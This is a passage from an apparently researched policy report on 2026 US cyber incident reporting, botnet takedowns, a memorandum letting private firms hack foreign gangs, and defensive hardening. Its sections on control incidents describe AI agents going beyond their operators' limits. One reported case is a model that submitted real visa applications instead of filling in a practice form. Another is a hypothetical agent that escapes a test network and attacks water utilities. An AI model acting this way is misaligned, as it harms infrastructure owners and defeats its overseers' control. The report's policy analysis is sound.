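Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the long-term authority ended, though the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. His members had already agreed to exchange information, so they were probably among the least likely to stop. A small utility deciding whether to send its first report might react differently, but the figures would not show a decision not to report.

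Legal protection alone doesn't produce much sharing. DHS runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes indicators between computers in a standard format. In 2018, when the Act was fully in force, about 190 organisations outside the federal government had joined, but only six were contributing indicators. In 2020 the department's inspector general found that many indicators came with too little context for recipients to act on them.

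In a follow-up review in 2024, the inspector general found that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators by 93 percent, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. The volume of indicators reportedly recovered in 2024, with a few contributors supplying most of it.

Free riding probably explains much of this. The totals are also a poor measure of usefulness, because even a million indicators may prevent nothing if they are out of date, and one telephone call can stop an attack. CISA said it sent more than 1,200 warnings in 2023 to organisations whose networks showed early signs of ransomware, often after a tip from a researcher or a technology company. Some acted in time, but nobody has published how many would have lost data without the warning.

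### A missing forum for owners and officials

Owners and officials also need to discuss matters that indicators don't cover, such as which pumping stations to protect first or how a region would cope without power. From 2006 they could do so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Federal law generally requires agencies that seek collective advice from outsiders to hold open meetings and publish records, but DHS had exempted CIPAC, so companies could describe their weaknesses without revealing them to attackers.

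DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025. Companies could still report incidents and speak to officials individually, but group meetings became legally riskier and many stopped. CIPAC's successor, ANCHOR-CI, appeared about 16 months later. When hackers linked to Iran disrupted industrial equipment in the spring of 2026, the government had no general forum for planning a response with owners. The lack of a forum probably did little to delay the April warning, which agencies could publish without a meeting. It more likely hindered slower work, such as agreeing in advance who would call the contractors that maintain equipment for several utilities.

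### Compulsory reports in the United States and Europe

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would make reporting mandatory rather than voluntary. Under the rule CISA proposed in April 2024, an owner would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. If an owner failed to report, CISA could demand information, issue a subpoena and refer the matter to the Justice Department.

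CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final incident-reporting rule. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still there in mid-November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gave early 2027 as the expected date for it to take effect. Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules. An owner could avoid reporting twice if it had already reported to another agency that had a suitable agreement with CISA.

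Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers need to connect reporting to its public purposes to harmonise these rules. The purpose affects the deadline. A report meant to warn other utilities has to arrive quickly, even if some of it turns out to be wrong, but one meant to help regulators count attacks can wait until the facts are clear.

Europe's NIS2 directive deals with this by asking for several reports on the same incident.

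| | CIRCIA, as proposed | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First notice** | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has happened | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident |
| **Fuller account** | Further reports when substantial new information emerges | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| **Final report** | No fixed date | Within one month of the 72-hour report |
| **Ransom payment** | Within 24 hours of payment | No separate deadline |
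| **Reply to the owner** | No fixed deadline | Within 24 hours of the first notice, where possible |

The early European notice needs little detail, but the owner has to say whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The national response team's reply may matter as much to a small utility, because the utility can ask the team for advice on what to do next. The deadlines are legal requirements and don't show how quickly owners and response teams act.

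In a campaign like the one against water utilities in July 2026, a CIRCIA report could arrive within the three-day deadline and still be too late to help the next utility. Many small utilities would not have to report, because the proposed rule covers water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. Braham was probably too small to have had to report its failed pump. CISA would still depend on voluntary reports from the utilities least able to protect themselves.

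### Control incidents and near misses

When the intruder is a rogue AI agent, its developer also becomes part of the information exchange. The developer may have a complete transcript of what the agent did but not know whose systems it affected, while the owner knows its systems were broken into but not by what. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such cases, three of them about reporting.

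NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures that ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it would not be the primary cause of a control incident. The definition is therefore very close to the usual meaning of a rogue agent, and it applies even if no one outside the company is affected.

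A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. An example would presumably be an agent finding an unguarded route out of its test network and stopping only because the test ends.

A control incident is one in which an AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. An incident can be both, as when a rogue agent breaks into a utility, but an agent can also exceed its limits without hacking anyone. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The agencies'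 own examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised movement of machinery, which would be the more serious of the two at a waterworks.

### What developers should report, and to whom

Under the three reporting practices, a developer should tell affected parties, the government and the public. National Law Review explains that affected parties include those whose systems the agent used only to reach another target. The developer should share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the incident for those parties. A transcript could save a utility days of work by showing which passwords the agent took and which machines it changed.

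The developer should also make any legally required reports to CISA or the police. After that, it can voluntarily send AI-specific information about incidents and near misses to two specialist centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. These reports should describe and explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage to computers. Where appropriate, the developer should tell the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

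This advice is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, not for owners whose systems an agent enters. The agencies say it may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, objects that none of the organisations affected in 2026 was training or evaluating an agent at the time. His firm works in incident response, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject, but he is right about the intended audience.

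He advises victims to treat the event as an intrusion and report it to CISA, the police and their industry's channels. They should also keep their logs longer, because some developers took more than 70 days to notify victims in 2026 and companies often delete logs after 90 days.

The agencies asked developers to set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders. This helps an owner who knows which developer to contact, but a utility that has only a strange login and an internet address wouldn't know. Its report would go to CISA, while the developer's AI-specific report would go to NIST and the NSA. If somebody compared the two, a matching time and address could identify the agent within minutes, far faster than most efforts to trace a human attacker. However, the agencies' practices are advice to developers and don't require any agency to compare the reports. On CISA's new form, a utility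 states whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, so it would presumably have to record a rogue agent as hacking.

CIRCIA would only partly fill the gap. Its proposed definition of an incident requires unauthorised harm to a computer system but not malice, so a utility would have to report a serious intrusion by an agent as it would any other. But the duty to report falls on the company that experiences the incident, so a developer whose agent broke into someone else's network would probably not have to report it unless its own systems were also harmed. The proposed rule also excludes near misses, because it requires actual harm.

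### Proposals to make AI incident reporting compulsory

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to develop recommendations on overseeing AI. In a statement relayed by UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the task force called reporting and remedying incidents a national security duty. A task force cannot create a legal duty just by announcing one, and the article mentioned no means of checking whether companies complied and no penalty if they did not.

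At its first official meeting on 15 October, the group assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Two days later the group's chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications to explain why it was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk. The group's recommendations are due in February 2027.

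How a law defines an incident can determine whether the state hears about it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there was an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But it counted a loss of control over a model only if someone died or was injured. A break-in at a utility in which an agent copied files would probably not have met that test.

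Developers have much the same reason to stay silent as utilities do. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew about it would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to the next company at risk. The 2015 Act and CIRCIA offer some legal protection in return for information, but the October practices cannot create any because they are only guidance. Daniel thinks the 2015 Act's existing definitions might cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to update them.

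Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), slides from the May workshop, suggests a compulsory repository under federal oversight and a channel for engineers to report failures anonymously. The anonymous channel may be more useful for near misses. A utility damaged by an agent may expose a developer that tries to hide the incident, but if an agent almost escapes a test network, nobody outside the developer is likely to know, so a penalty for silence would be hard to enforce. The government would have to rely on whistleblowers or make it safe for the developer to come forward.

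NIST intends to examine what AI incident reports should contain and how organisations should share them, but has set no deadlines for the work. MeriTalk reported that participants at NIST's workshop wanted investigators to have the prompts and outputs that explain an agent's behaviour, but worried that these may reveal sensitive information.

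## How attackers are disrupted, and the part companies play

Once investigators identify an attacker's servers, somebody has to disable them. American policy mostly treats this as the state's job, since no single company has enough reason to pay for it. But companies often notice the attacker first and own many of the machines and accounts it depends on. Some go to court and shut down the attacker's servers themselves. Since August 2026, the US government has also planned to let selected companies break into foreign criminals' computers on its behalf.

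### The stages of a takedown

A takedown usually has four stages: identifying the machines the attacker is using, obtaining legal authority to act on them, disabling or cleaning them, and telling their owners. The owners are often innocent, because many attackers work through a botnet, a network of infected computers or routers controlled by a few command servers.

In early 2021, hackers used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to break into tens of thousands of servers. They left many of the servers with a web shell, a small script that let them return and send commands to the server over the internet. Security firms spotted the intrusions, and Microsoft released a patch on 2 March. The patch fixed the flaws but did not remove web shells already installed. By April, most owners had dealt with the problem, but hundreds of American servers still had web shells left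 by one of the hacking groups.

The FBI asked a federal judge in Houston for a warrant. Since 2016, one judge has been able to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in many parts of the country, so the FBI did not have to apply to dozens of courts. Agents then connected to each web shell, copied it as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete it. They emailed the owners afterwards, or asked internet providers to pass on the message.

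The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April 2021. FBI agents had not patched the servers or looked for other malware, so hackers could break into an unpatched server again the next day. No published figures show how often that happened. The agents had a judge's approval to enter private companies' computers without asking the companies. Australia's step-in power lets officials do much the same with a minister's approval.

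### The KV botnet

The KV botnet consisted mainly of old Cisco and NetGear routers in homes and small offices. The manufacturers no longer issued security updates for most of them. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, sent its traffic through these routers so that its intrusions into American energy, water and transport companies seemed to come from ordinary local addresses.

Researchers at Lumen, an American telecommunications company, tracked the botnet through traffic on its network. In December 2023 the FBI, again with a judge's approval, remotely deleted the malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked their connections to the machines controlling them. The FBI had tested the commands on the same router models to make sure they would not interfere with normal use. The Justice Department announced the operation on 31 January 2024, and the FBI contacted the routers' owners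 directly or through their internet providers.

The blocking ended when someone restarted the router, which could then be infected again. Lumen saw the hackers try to retake about 2,100 NetGear routers over three days in early December. It blocked traffic to their new servers, and by January it considered the botnet largely inactive. But in November 2024, the security firm SecurityScorecard reported that the group was rebuilding the botnet.

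### TrickBot

The TrickBot botnet had infected more than a million computers since 2016. Its operators stole bank passwords and sold ransomware gangs access to the infected machines. In September and October 2020, US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyber operations, disrupted the botnet by sending infected computers a false configuration file that cut them off from their controllers. Officials who described the operation to The Washington Post wanted to protect the November election and did not expect to destroy the botnet permanently.

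Microsoft acted separately, suing TrickBot's unnamed operators in Virginia. It argued, among other things, that they had infringed its copyright by using its code. On 6 October the court ordered hosting companies to disable the servers Microsoft had identified. Telecommunications and security companies in several countries helped. Microsoft said that by 18 October it had disabled 120 of 128 servers, including all but one of the 59 the operators had added since the operation began.

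TrickBot recovered. At the end of October federal agencies warned hospitals about ransomware from criminals who used it, and by January 2021 researchers were seeing new campaigns. The security firm Check Point later counted about 140,000 infected machines between November 2020 and early 2022. This is a slower rate than in the four years before the takedown, so TrickBot may have come back smaller, but Microsoft and Check Point may have counted differently. The operators retired it in February 2022.

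| | Exchange web shells (2021) | KV botnet (2023) | TrickBot (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who identified the machines** | Security firms, Microsoft and the FBI | Lumen and the FBI | Microsoft and its partners; Cyber Command separately |
| **Legal authority** | Search warrant | Search warrants | Civil court order; military authority |
| **Who disabled or cleaned them** | FBI | FBI | Hosting companies under the court order; Cyber Command |
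| **Who told the owners** | FBI and internet providers | FBI and internet providers | Internet providers and national response teams |
| **Machines affected** | Hundreds of servers | Hundreds of routers | 120 command servers |
| **Attackers' recovery** | No published figures | New attempts within days; rebuilding reported within a year | New servers within days; new campaigns within about three months |

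In all three cases, companies did much of the work to find the machines. The state mattered most at the second stage, because both the FBI and Microsoft needed a judge's order. The FBI has since adopted a similar division as policy. Under its first public cyber strategy, released on 9 September 2026, the partner with the strongest authority, access or capability leads each phase of an operation, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*. The strategy also includes a programme to develop tools for remote surveillance and disruption, which FBI agents would use with a court's approval when ordinary investigation is not enough.

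Two of the three takedowns gave defenders months of relief at most, which could still help before an election or while hospitals install patches. None of the three put the attackers in prison. Arrests can have a more lasting effect, but they take years. In November 2026, Ukrainian prosecutors announced that they and the FBI had exposed a ransomware network that included former members of Conti, the gang that had taken on many of TrickBot's developers. UNN's *Ukraine and the FBI expose a hacker network extorting over $40 million* reports that police carried out 66 searches. Prosecutors had identified at least 27 members but had only four in custody.

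### Companies doing the state's work

In *Public-Private Cybersecurity* (2017), the law professor Kristen Eichensehr argued that the United States had drifted into a system in which companies perform functions normally associated with government. Her main examples included taking down botnets, fixing software flaws, tracing attacks to foreign governments and defending private networks against foreign states' hackers. The government sometimes behaved more like a customer than a regulator, for instance by buying information about software flaws.

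Governments usually hand work to a company through a contract, which sets out what the company must do and lets officials hold it to account. Eichensehr pointed out that companies in cybersecurity often choose the work themselves, without such a contract. Microsoft, for example, can sue a botnet's operators without being asked by the Justice Department. She thought that companies' actions mostly served the public at the time, but that this was partly luck and could change. She also noted that the government itself can threaten public values, so giving it all the work would not remove the problem.

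Microsoft's 2014 case against No-IP, an internet address service, shows how disrupting attackers can go wrong. Criminals were using No-IP's addresses to control infected computers. A judge, without hearing from No-IP, let Microsoft take over more than 20 of No-IP's domains to filter out the criminals. Microsoft's filter could not handle the traffic, and No-IP said that millions of innocent users lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days, and the companies settled.

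A judge who hears only one side may well miss such a mistake. The FBI also obtains warrants without the attacker or the machines' owners in court, but the Constitution restricts what its agents may search and seize. Those limits generally do not apply to a company acting on its own behalf.

Companies can also disrupt attackers without going to court, as long as they act on their own services. On 19 November 2026 the Homeland Security Task Force, a network of American law enforcement agencies, opened a Threat Disruption Center that relies on companies acting in this way. Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026) explains that investigators pass intelligence to companies, which can then pause a victim's payment, take down a web domain or ban an account under their own terms of service. The agencies still handle investigations, prosecutions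 and court-approved seizures.

Even the centre's main investigative software is private. *US launches cybercrime center with TRM Labs to help trace crypto* (The Block, 2026) reports that TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, received a $94.66 million contract in July to support the operation. According to TRM Labs, the centre had already moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites and had identified 101 new fraud networks (Greig, 2026, *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime*). These figures come from the contractor and count actions, not money saved. Criminals can often replace a website in minutes, so the number of sites taken down is a poor measure of how much fraud the centre prevented.

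Closing an attacker's account is interdiction, and a company can do it without asking the state. American law reserves for the state only the much narrower power to enter someone else's computer without permission, or to authorise others to do so.

### The ban on hacking back

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, with no exception for victims of hacking. A utility may watch an intruder inside its own network and remove it. If its staff follow the intruder back to a server in another country and delete the stolen files there, they probably commit a crime under both American law and that country's law. The Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by government agencies, so the FBI can delete such files when it has legal authorisation.

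Companies have complained about the ban for years. They own most of the systems that attackers use or target, and they employ many of the best investigators, but they have to wait for a government with too few agents to pursue every gang. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) notes that businesses, scholars and politicians have all joined the debate. In 2017 and again in 2019, Tom Graves, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill that would have let victims go outside their own networks to identify an attacker, interrupt an attack or destroy their stolen files, if they told the FBI first. Congress did not pass it.

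The KV botnet illustrates the main objection. A power company that traced a Volt Typhoon intrusion to its apparent source would have found a router in an American home or small office. Disabling it would have cut off an innocent owner, possibly a doctor's surgery, while the hackers switched to another router. The FBI had court approval and had tested its commands on the same router models. A victim under attack would probably not have had time to run such tests.

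A victim might also damage evidence that the police need, or provoke a foreign government. Graves's bill would have dealt with some of this by requiring victims to notify the FBI, but they would not have needed its approval and would still have decided whom to pursue.

### The memorandum of August 2026

President Trump's National Cyber Strategy of March 2026 said the administration would "unleash the private sector" to help identify and disrupt hostile networks. Before its release there was speculation that it might allow hacking back, according to WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). A strategy cannot change criminal law, however. Contractors at a security conference that month supported the effort, but many wanted to know where offence ended and defence began, Defense One (2026) reported in April. An executive order signed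 the same day as the strategy told agencies to draw up a plan against foreign gangs that commit computer crime.

On 12 August the president went further with *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), a memorandum that orders a programme in which private American companies may conduct cyber operations against such gangs under government control. The National Coordination Center, the Homeland Security Task Force's headquarters, is to run it. The Justice Department and DHS each appoint one of its two directors.

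Companies may conduct two kinds of operation. In a "cyber surveillance operation", a company secretly enters a computer to collect information, which the government may use to plan a later attack. In a "cyber effects operation", it manipulates, disrupts or destroys computers, data or physical equipment that computers control. For example, a company might first copy a ransomware gang's list of victims from its server and later wipe the server.

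A company must pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the two departments before it can take part. The government is to set minimum standards for companies' technical skill, staff, premises and record in conducting cyber operations. The standards must accommodate small specialist firms as well as large ones, and officials must reassess each company at least once a year.

The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company would forfeit if it broke its contract. The minimum is less than a quarter of the ransom Colonial Pipeline paid in 2021. The memorandum does not provide for using the money to compensate anyone an operation harms, and it gives outsiders no right they could enforce against the government in court.

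The two directors must review each proposed operation together and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force or armed attack under international law. Before an operation, agencies must also check that it would not interfere with police, military, diplomatic or intelligence work. Part of this procedure is in a classified annex.

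A company that unintentionally targets an American or a computer in the United States must stop at once, limit how much of the collected information it keeps and tell the coordination centre. It must also report any imminent attack on American infrastructure that it discovers. The centre then has to inform the Justice Department, but the memorandum does not specify who should warn the infrastructure's owner.

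An eligible target is a foreign group that commits computer-enabled crime against the American government, Americans or American interests. The group must not be part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under the direction of one. Officials are to assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that sometimes works for a foreign intelligence service could therefore be a target.

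Under the memorandum, a victim still may not hack back by entering the attacker's computer, and a participating company may do so only in an approved operation. But the company can make a commercial agreement with a victim, receive information about the attack and use it to propose an operation. A legal analysis published by Mondaq (2026) calls this a potential new way for victims to respond. Such agreements could also give large companies more influence over which gangs the government pursues first, because large companies can better afford them. States and towns may make them too, which could help a public water utility if its town can pay for one.

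### What has happened since August

The two directors had 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to write the programme's operating procedures. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported on 15 October that the administration was still arranging who would lead the programme. The procedures were therefore probably not finished on time. The government had also not settled how to pay or protect companies.

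By late November the government had not published any procedures, and there was no public report of an operation by a participating company. This is only weak evidence that nothing had happened, because companies try to keep surveillance operations undetected and the government may not publish its procedures in full. The directors' first progress report is due in February 2027, but it goes to two White House officials and does not have to be made public.

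One of them is the national cyber director. In November, President Trump removed Sean Cairncross, who had presented the March strategy, from that post and nominated the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026).

The government's reported successes that month came from conventional police work. The Justice Department announced fraud charges against more than 800 people. Tom's Hardware's *US DOJ touts "largest-ever" crackdown on scammers across the globe* also describes an FBI-led operation that closed 29 scam compounds in Asia, Africa and the Middle East with help from foreign police. The FBI says it seized nearly $17 billion. These results show that governments can disrupt large criminal groups without hiring private hackers,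 but not whether private hackers could have sped up the work.

### Arguments over private operations

The administration argues that American companies have scale, speed and capacity that it has not yet fully used against criminal networks. Outside help could also make up for the government's shortage of skilled staff. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*, a critical article, acknowledges that this is one of the aims.

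More skilled staff would speed up operations only if a shortage of them is the main cause of delay. In the Exchange and KV operations, the FBI also needed time to obtain a judge's approval or to test its commands. Under the memorandum, every operation must pass through two directors and a check with several departments. If companies propose hundreds of operations, the proposals may be held up at this stage. The memorandum directs the centre to automate parts of the work where appropriate, but reducing human review would weaken the main safeguard.

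Lawyers have focused on the risks to companies. According to the analysis published by Mondaq, it is unclear whether the computer crime law's exception for government agencies covers contractors. US states also have their own computer crime laws, and people harmed by an operation might sue. *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) warns that participating firms may not be able to rely on immunity. US approval also does not bind courts in the country where the target's server is, so a company's employees could risk arrest when they travel.

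Participating companies could also face retaliation. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that poorly controlled operations could lead hostile governments that work with criminals to step up their attacks, including on companies outside the programme.

This danger is greatest where criminals have official protection. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* that criminal hackers in Russia are hard to distinguish from the government. The memorandum's assumption that a gang is independent makes an operation easier to approve, but does not change how Moscow would react if the gang turned out to be working for it. Requiring some positive evidence of independence would lower that risk, but would mean leaving many Russian gangs alone.

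Fair Observer also notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilians for national defence 16 days after the memorandum. The timing alone is weak evidence that the revision was a response, because a government would normally need far longer to prepare one.

The programme could also make owners less willing to share information. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, is quoted in Fair Observer warning that it would be harmful if data that companies supply to block attacks were also used for surveillance and destructive operations. A utility that sends its logs to a security firm may not want them used to attack a foreign gang. Participating companies must tell the coordination centre about their commercial agreements, but the memorandum does not require them to tell a customer that its logs have led to an operation.

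How much these objections matter depends largely on the missing procedures. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* argues that the memorandum lacks details that will decide whether it works. The existing rules are still much stricter than a general right to hack back, because an official must approve the target before anyone acts. The $1 million bond is a weaker safeguard, since it is optional and could be far smaller than the damage from one mistake.

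### Targets with no criminal group behind them

The memorandum was written for gangs, and its definition of a target fits a rogue AI agent badly. Suppose an agent escapes from an American developer's test, rents servers in Romania and breaks into water utilities from there. The developer is American, so it is not a foreign group, and the agent is not a group in the ordinary sense. Even a hundred copies of the agent would be hard to describe as a group that "conducts cyber-enabled crime", because American criminal law applies to people and organisations, not to software.

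The assumption about foreign governments would not help, because it applies only once officials have found a foreign group. Officials could still approve an operation if they mistook the agent for a criminal group. A company that then discovered its target was an agent would presumably have to stop, even if it had just found the machines the agent was running on, because the programme may target only criminal groups.

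An agent that a foreign gang controls is a simpler case, because the gang is an eligible target even if the agent sometimes disobeys it. The case is harder when an agent escapes from a foreign laboratory, because the laboratory might be a foreign group but has not necessarily committed a crime by losing control of its software.

The president could widen the definition by signing another memorandum, though that would leave open whether the exception in the computer crime law covers contractors. The FBI may have an easier route, since it can investigate a break-in and apply for a warrant before anyone knows whether a person was behind it. But if it learned that no one had intended harm, a judge might question whether there was still a crime to justify a further warrant.

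Participating companies might use AI agents themselves. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that such agents would make an operation more likely to go beyond what officials approved, so a company could lose its bond before its staff noticed the problem. The programme could then create rogue agents, which it has no authority to pursue.

### Japan's police and armed forces

Japan has given public officials the task of entering attackers' computers. Its parliament passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025, which is due to take full effect by 2027. The law lets designated police officers enter a server being used for an attack and disable it, even if the server is abroad. The prime minister can order the armed forces to respond to an especially organised and planned attack from abroad on important computers. Officials normally need prior approval from an independent commission, but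 in an emergency they can act first and report afterwards. They must also consult the foreign minister before acting on a server in another country.

Companies still play a large part in the Japanese system. Infrastructure owners must report intrusions, and the government can obtain data about international traffic from telecommunications companies to look for signs of an attack. It may analyse technical details such as internet addresses but not the contents of messages, because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. As in the American takedowns, private companies supply much of the information that officials need to find a server, but Japan has no equivalent of the American programme's private operators.

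Using Japanese officials instead of contractors avoids some of the disputes over immunity and commercial motives, but it doesn't remove the danger of retaliation. A foreign government may object even more strongly to Japanese officials entering a server on its territory than to a private company doing so. Japan also has to recruit enough skilled officers, while the United States can hire companies that already employ them. The public record of Japan's use of its powers is too limited to show which approach disrupts more attacks.

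The Japanese police power is better suited to a rogue agent, because its main conditions are that a computer is being used for an attack and that there is an urgent risk of serious harm to people or property. Police would not first have to show that a criminal group was responsible. The power to use the armed forces might be harder to apply, since it concerns an organised and planned act by someone outside Japan, and an escaped agent may act without anyone having planned it.

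## Hardening against AI agents without autonomous defenders

Even under a law like Japan's, police need time to find and disable the server that an AI agent is using. Meanwhile, the agent can keep trying passwords and looking for flaws in a utility's systems. Most of the measures that can stop it are older than today's AI and don't need AI to run. But engineers developed them to keep out human intruders, and some work partly because people are slow or lack the skill to get around them.

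### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Least privilege means giving each person, program and machine only the access it needs. If a contractor's account can read a pump's data but not change its settings, an agent that steals the contractor's password can't use it to stop the pump. Most systems already have the necessary controls, so the measure mainly takes staff time, to decide who needs what access and to cancel it when people change jobs. It fails when staff find it too inconvenient and work around it, for example by all sharing one administrator's password in case of an emergency at night.

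A physical switch can enforce the same principle. Triconex controllers, which shut down industrial equipment when it becomes dangerous, have a key switch that prevents reprogramming when it is in its normal position. In 2017, hackers installed malicious software on Triconex controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, where staff had left the switch in the programming position.

AI has made least privilege less reliable on ordinary computers. In October 2026 OpenAI ran an automated system, built on an unreleased model, against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that it produced 948 working programs that gave an ordinary user full control of a standard desktop version of Linux. The run cost about $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per program, while the hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for one.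 An owner should probably assume that a capable agent can take over any unpatched Linux machine on which it gets an ordinary account. The damage then depends on what else that machine can reach.

Network separation keeps an agent that gets in through an office email from going straight on to the pumps. The plant's controllers sit on their own network, and a firewall lets only a few kinds of traffic through from the office. A company that has tested its separation is less likely to have to shut down its plant after an office break-in, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021. The company has to buy duplicate equipment, and engineers may have to drive to a site instead of logging in remotely. Separation fails if the plant has an unrecorded connection, such as the cellular modems that CISA warned about in 2026, or if someone carries an infected USB stick across.

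A one-way data link, or data diode, is stricter than a firewall. In a typical design, the plant's end of an optical cable has a light source and the office end has only a detector. Managers can see the plant's readings, but nothing at the office end can send a signal back. An intruder might change a firewall's settings or exploit a flaw in its software, whereas a diode blocks incoming traffic physically. Many American nuclear plants use such links to protect their most important systems.

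Diodes cost far more than ordinary firewalls and rule out remote repairs. Software updates have to enter by another route, which needs its own protection. A two-way connection added later for a supplier's convenience would remove the diode's protection. Diodes are also unsuitable for unstaffed pumping stations that have to receive instructions from a control room, and many small utilities depend on such stations.

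### Memory-safe and verified software

Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Programming languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, as its developers wrote more of their new code in such languages. These figures don't measure successful attacks, but they show that a supplier can make progress without rewriting all its old software.

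A utility can ask its suppliers for memory-safe products but can rarely make them itself. The suppliers have to retrain programmers, and plant controllers often stay in service for decades, so the benefit arrives slowly. Safe languages also don't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) has published a list of flaws found in its own scans, which includes memory errors in open62541, software that lets industrial machines communicate, and a complete login bypass in Rocket.Chat, a messaging program. A safe language would probably not have prevented the login bypass.

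In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do and prove mathematically that the program meets it, with a computer checking each step. The proof covers every possible input, including the millions an AI agent may try in an hour. If the proof's assumptions are true, the guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker being slow or unskilled.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested the idea on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Professional hackers first spent six weeks with each vehicle's documents and source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle, and could take control of a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes what happened after researchers rebuilt the software.

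In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new version was free of memory errors and would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The hackers got another six weeks, again with all the source code, but could not break in remotely. The rebuilt quadcopter kept almost all of the original's functions, but only about 80 percent of those for satellite navigation.

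The second phase was closer to the situation of a utility, which can't replace all its old software at once. The researchers left an ordinary Linux system and a camera program on the quadcopter, but separated them from the critical software with seL4, a verified microkernel (the small central part of an operating system that controls what each program can reach). This time the hackers started with full control of the Linux system. They attacked during a flight and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. They also failed to break out of the same kind of partition on a Boeing helicopter, whose safety pilot had noticed no difference in handling.

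Proving software correct takes a lot of work. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code and needed about 480,000 lines of proof. Its designers spent two person-years building it and 11 more proving it correct. In a standard test of passing messages between programs, seL4 took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified alternative. Fisher and colleagues advise verifying only the parts the rest depends on and writing the proof alongside the code, because proving existing software correct is harder.

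HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access. A proof also covers only the parts of a system included in it. When other researchers tested CompCert, a verified program that translates code for computers to run, they found mistakes in parts the proof did not cover. They found none in the verified core after about six years of processor time. The HACMS hackers were people working for six weeks, so their failure is weaker evidence about defence against a 2026 AI model than the proofs are.

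### Backups and manual operation

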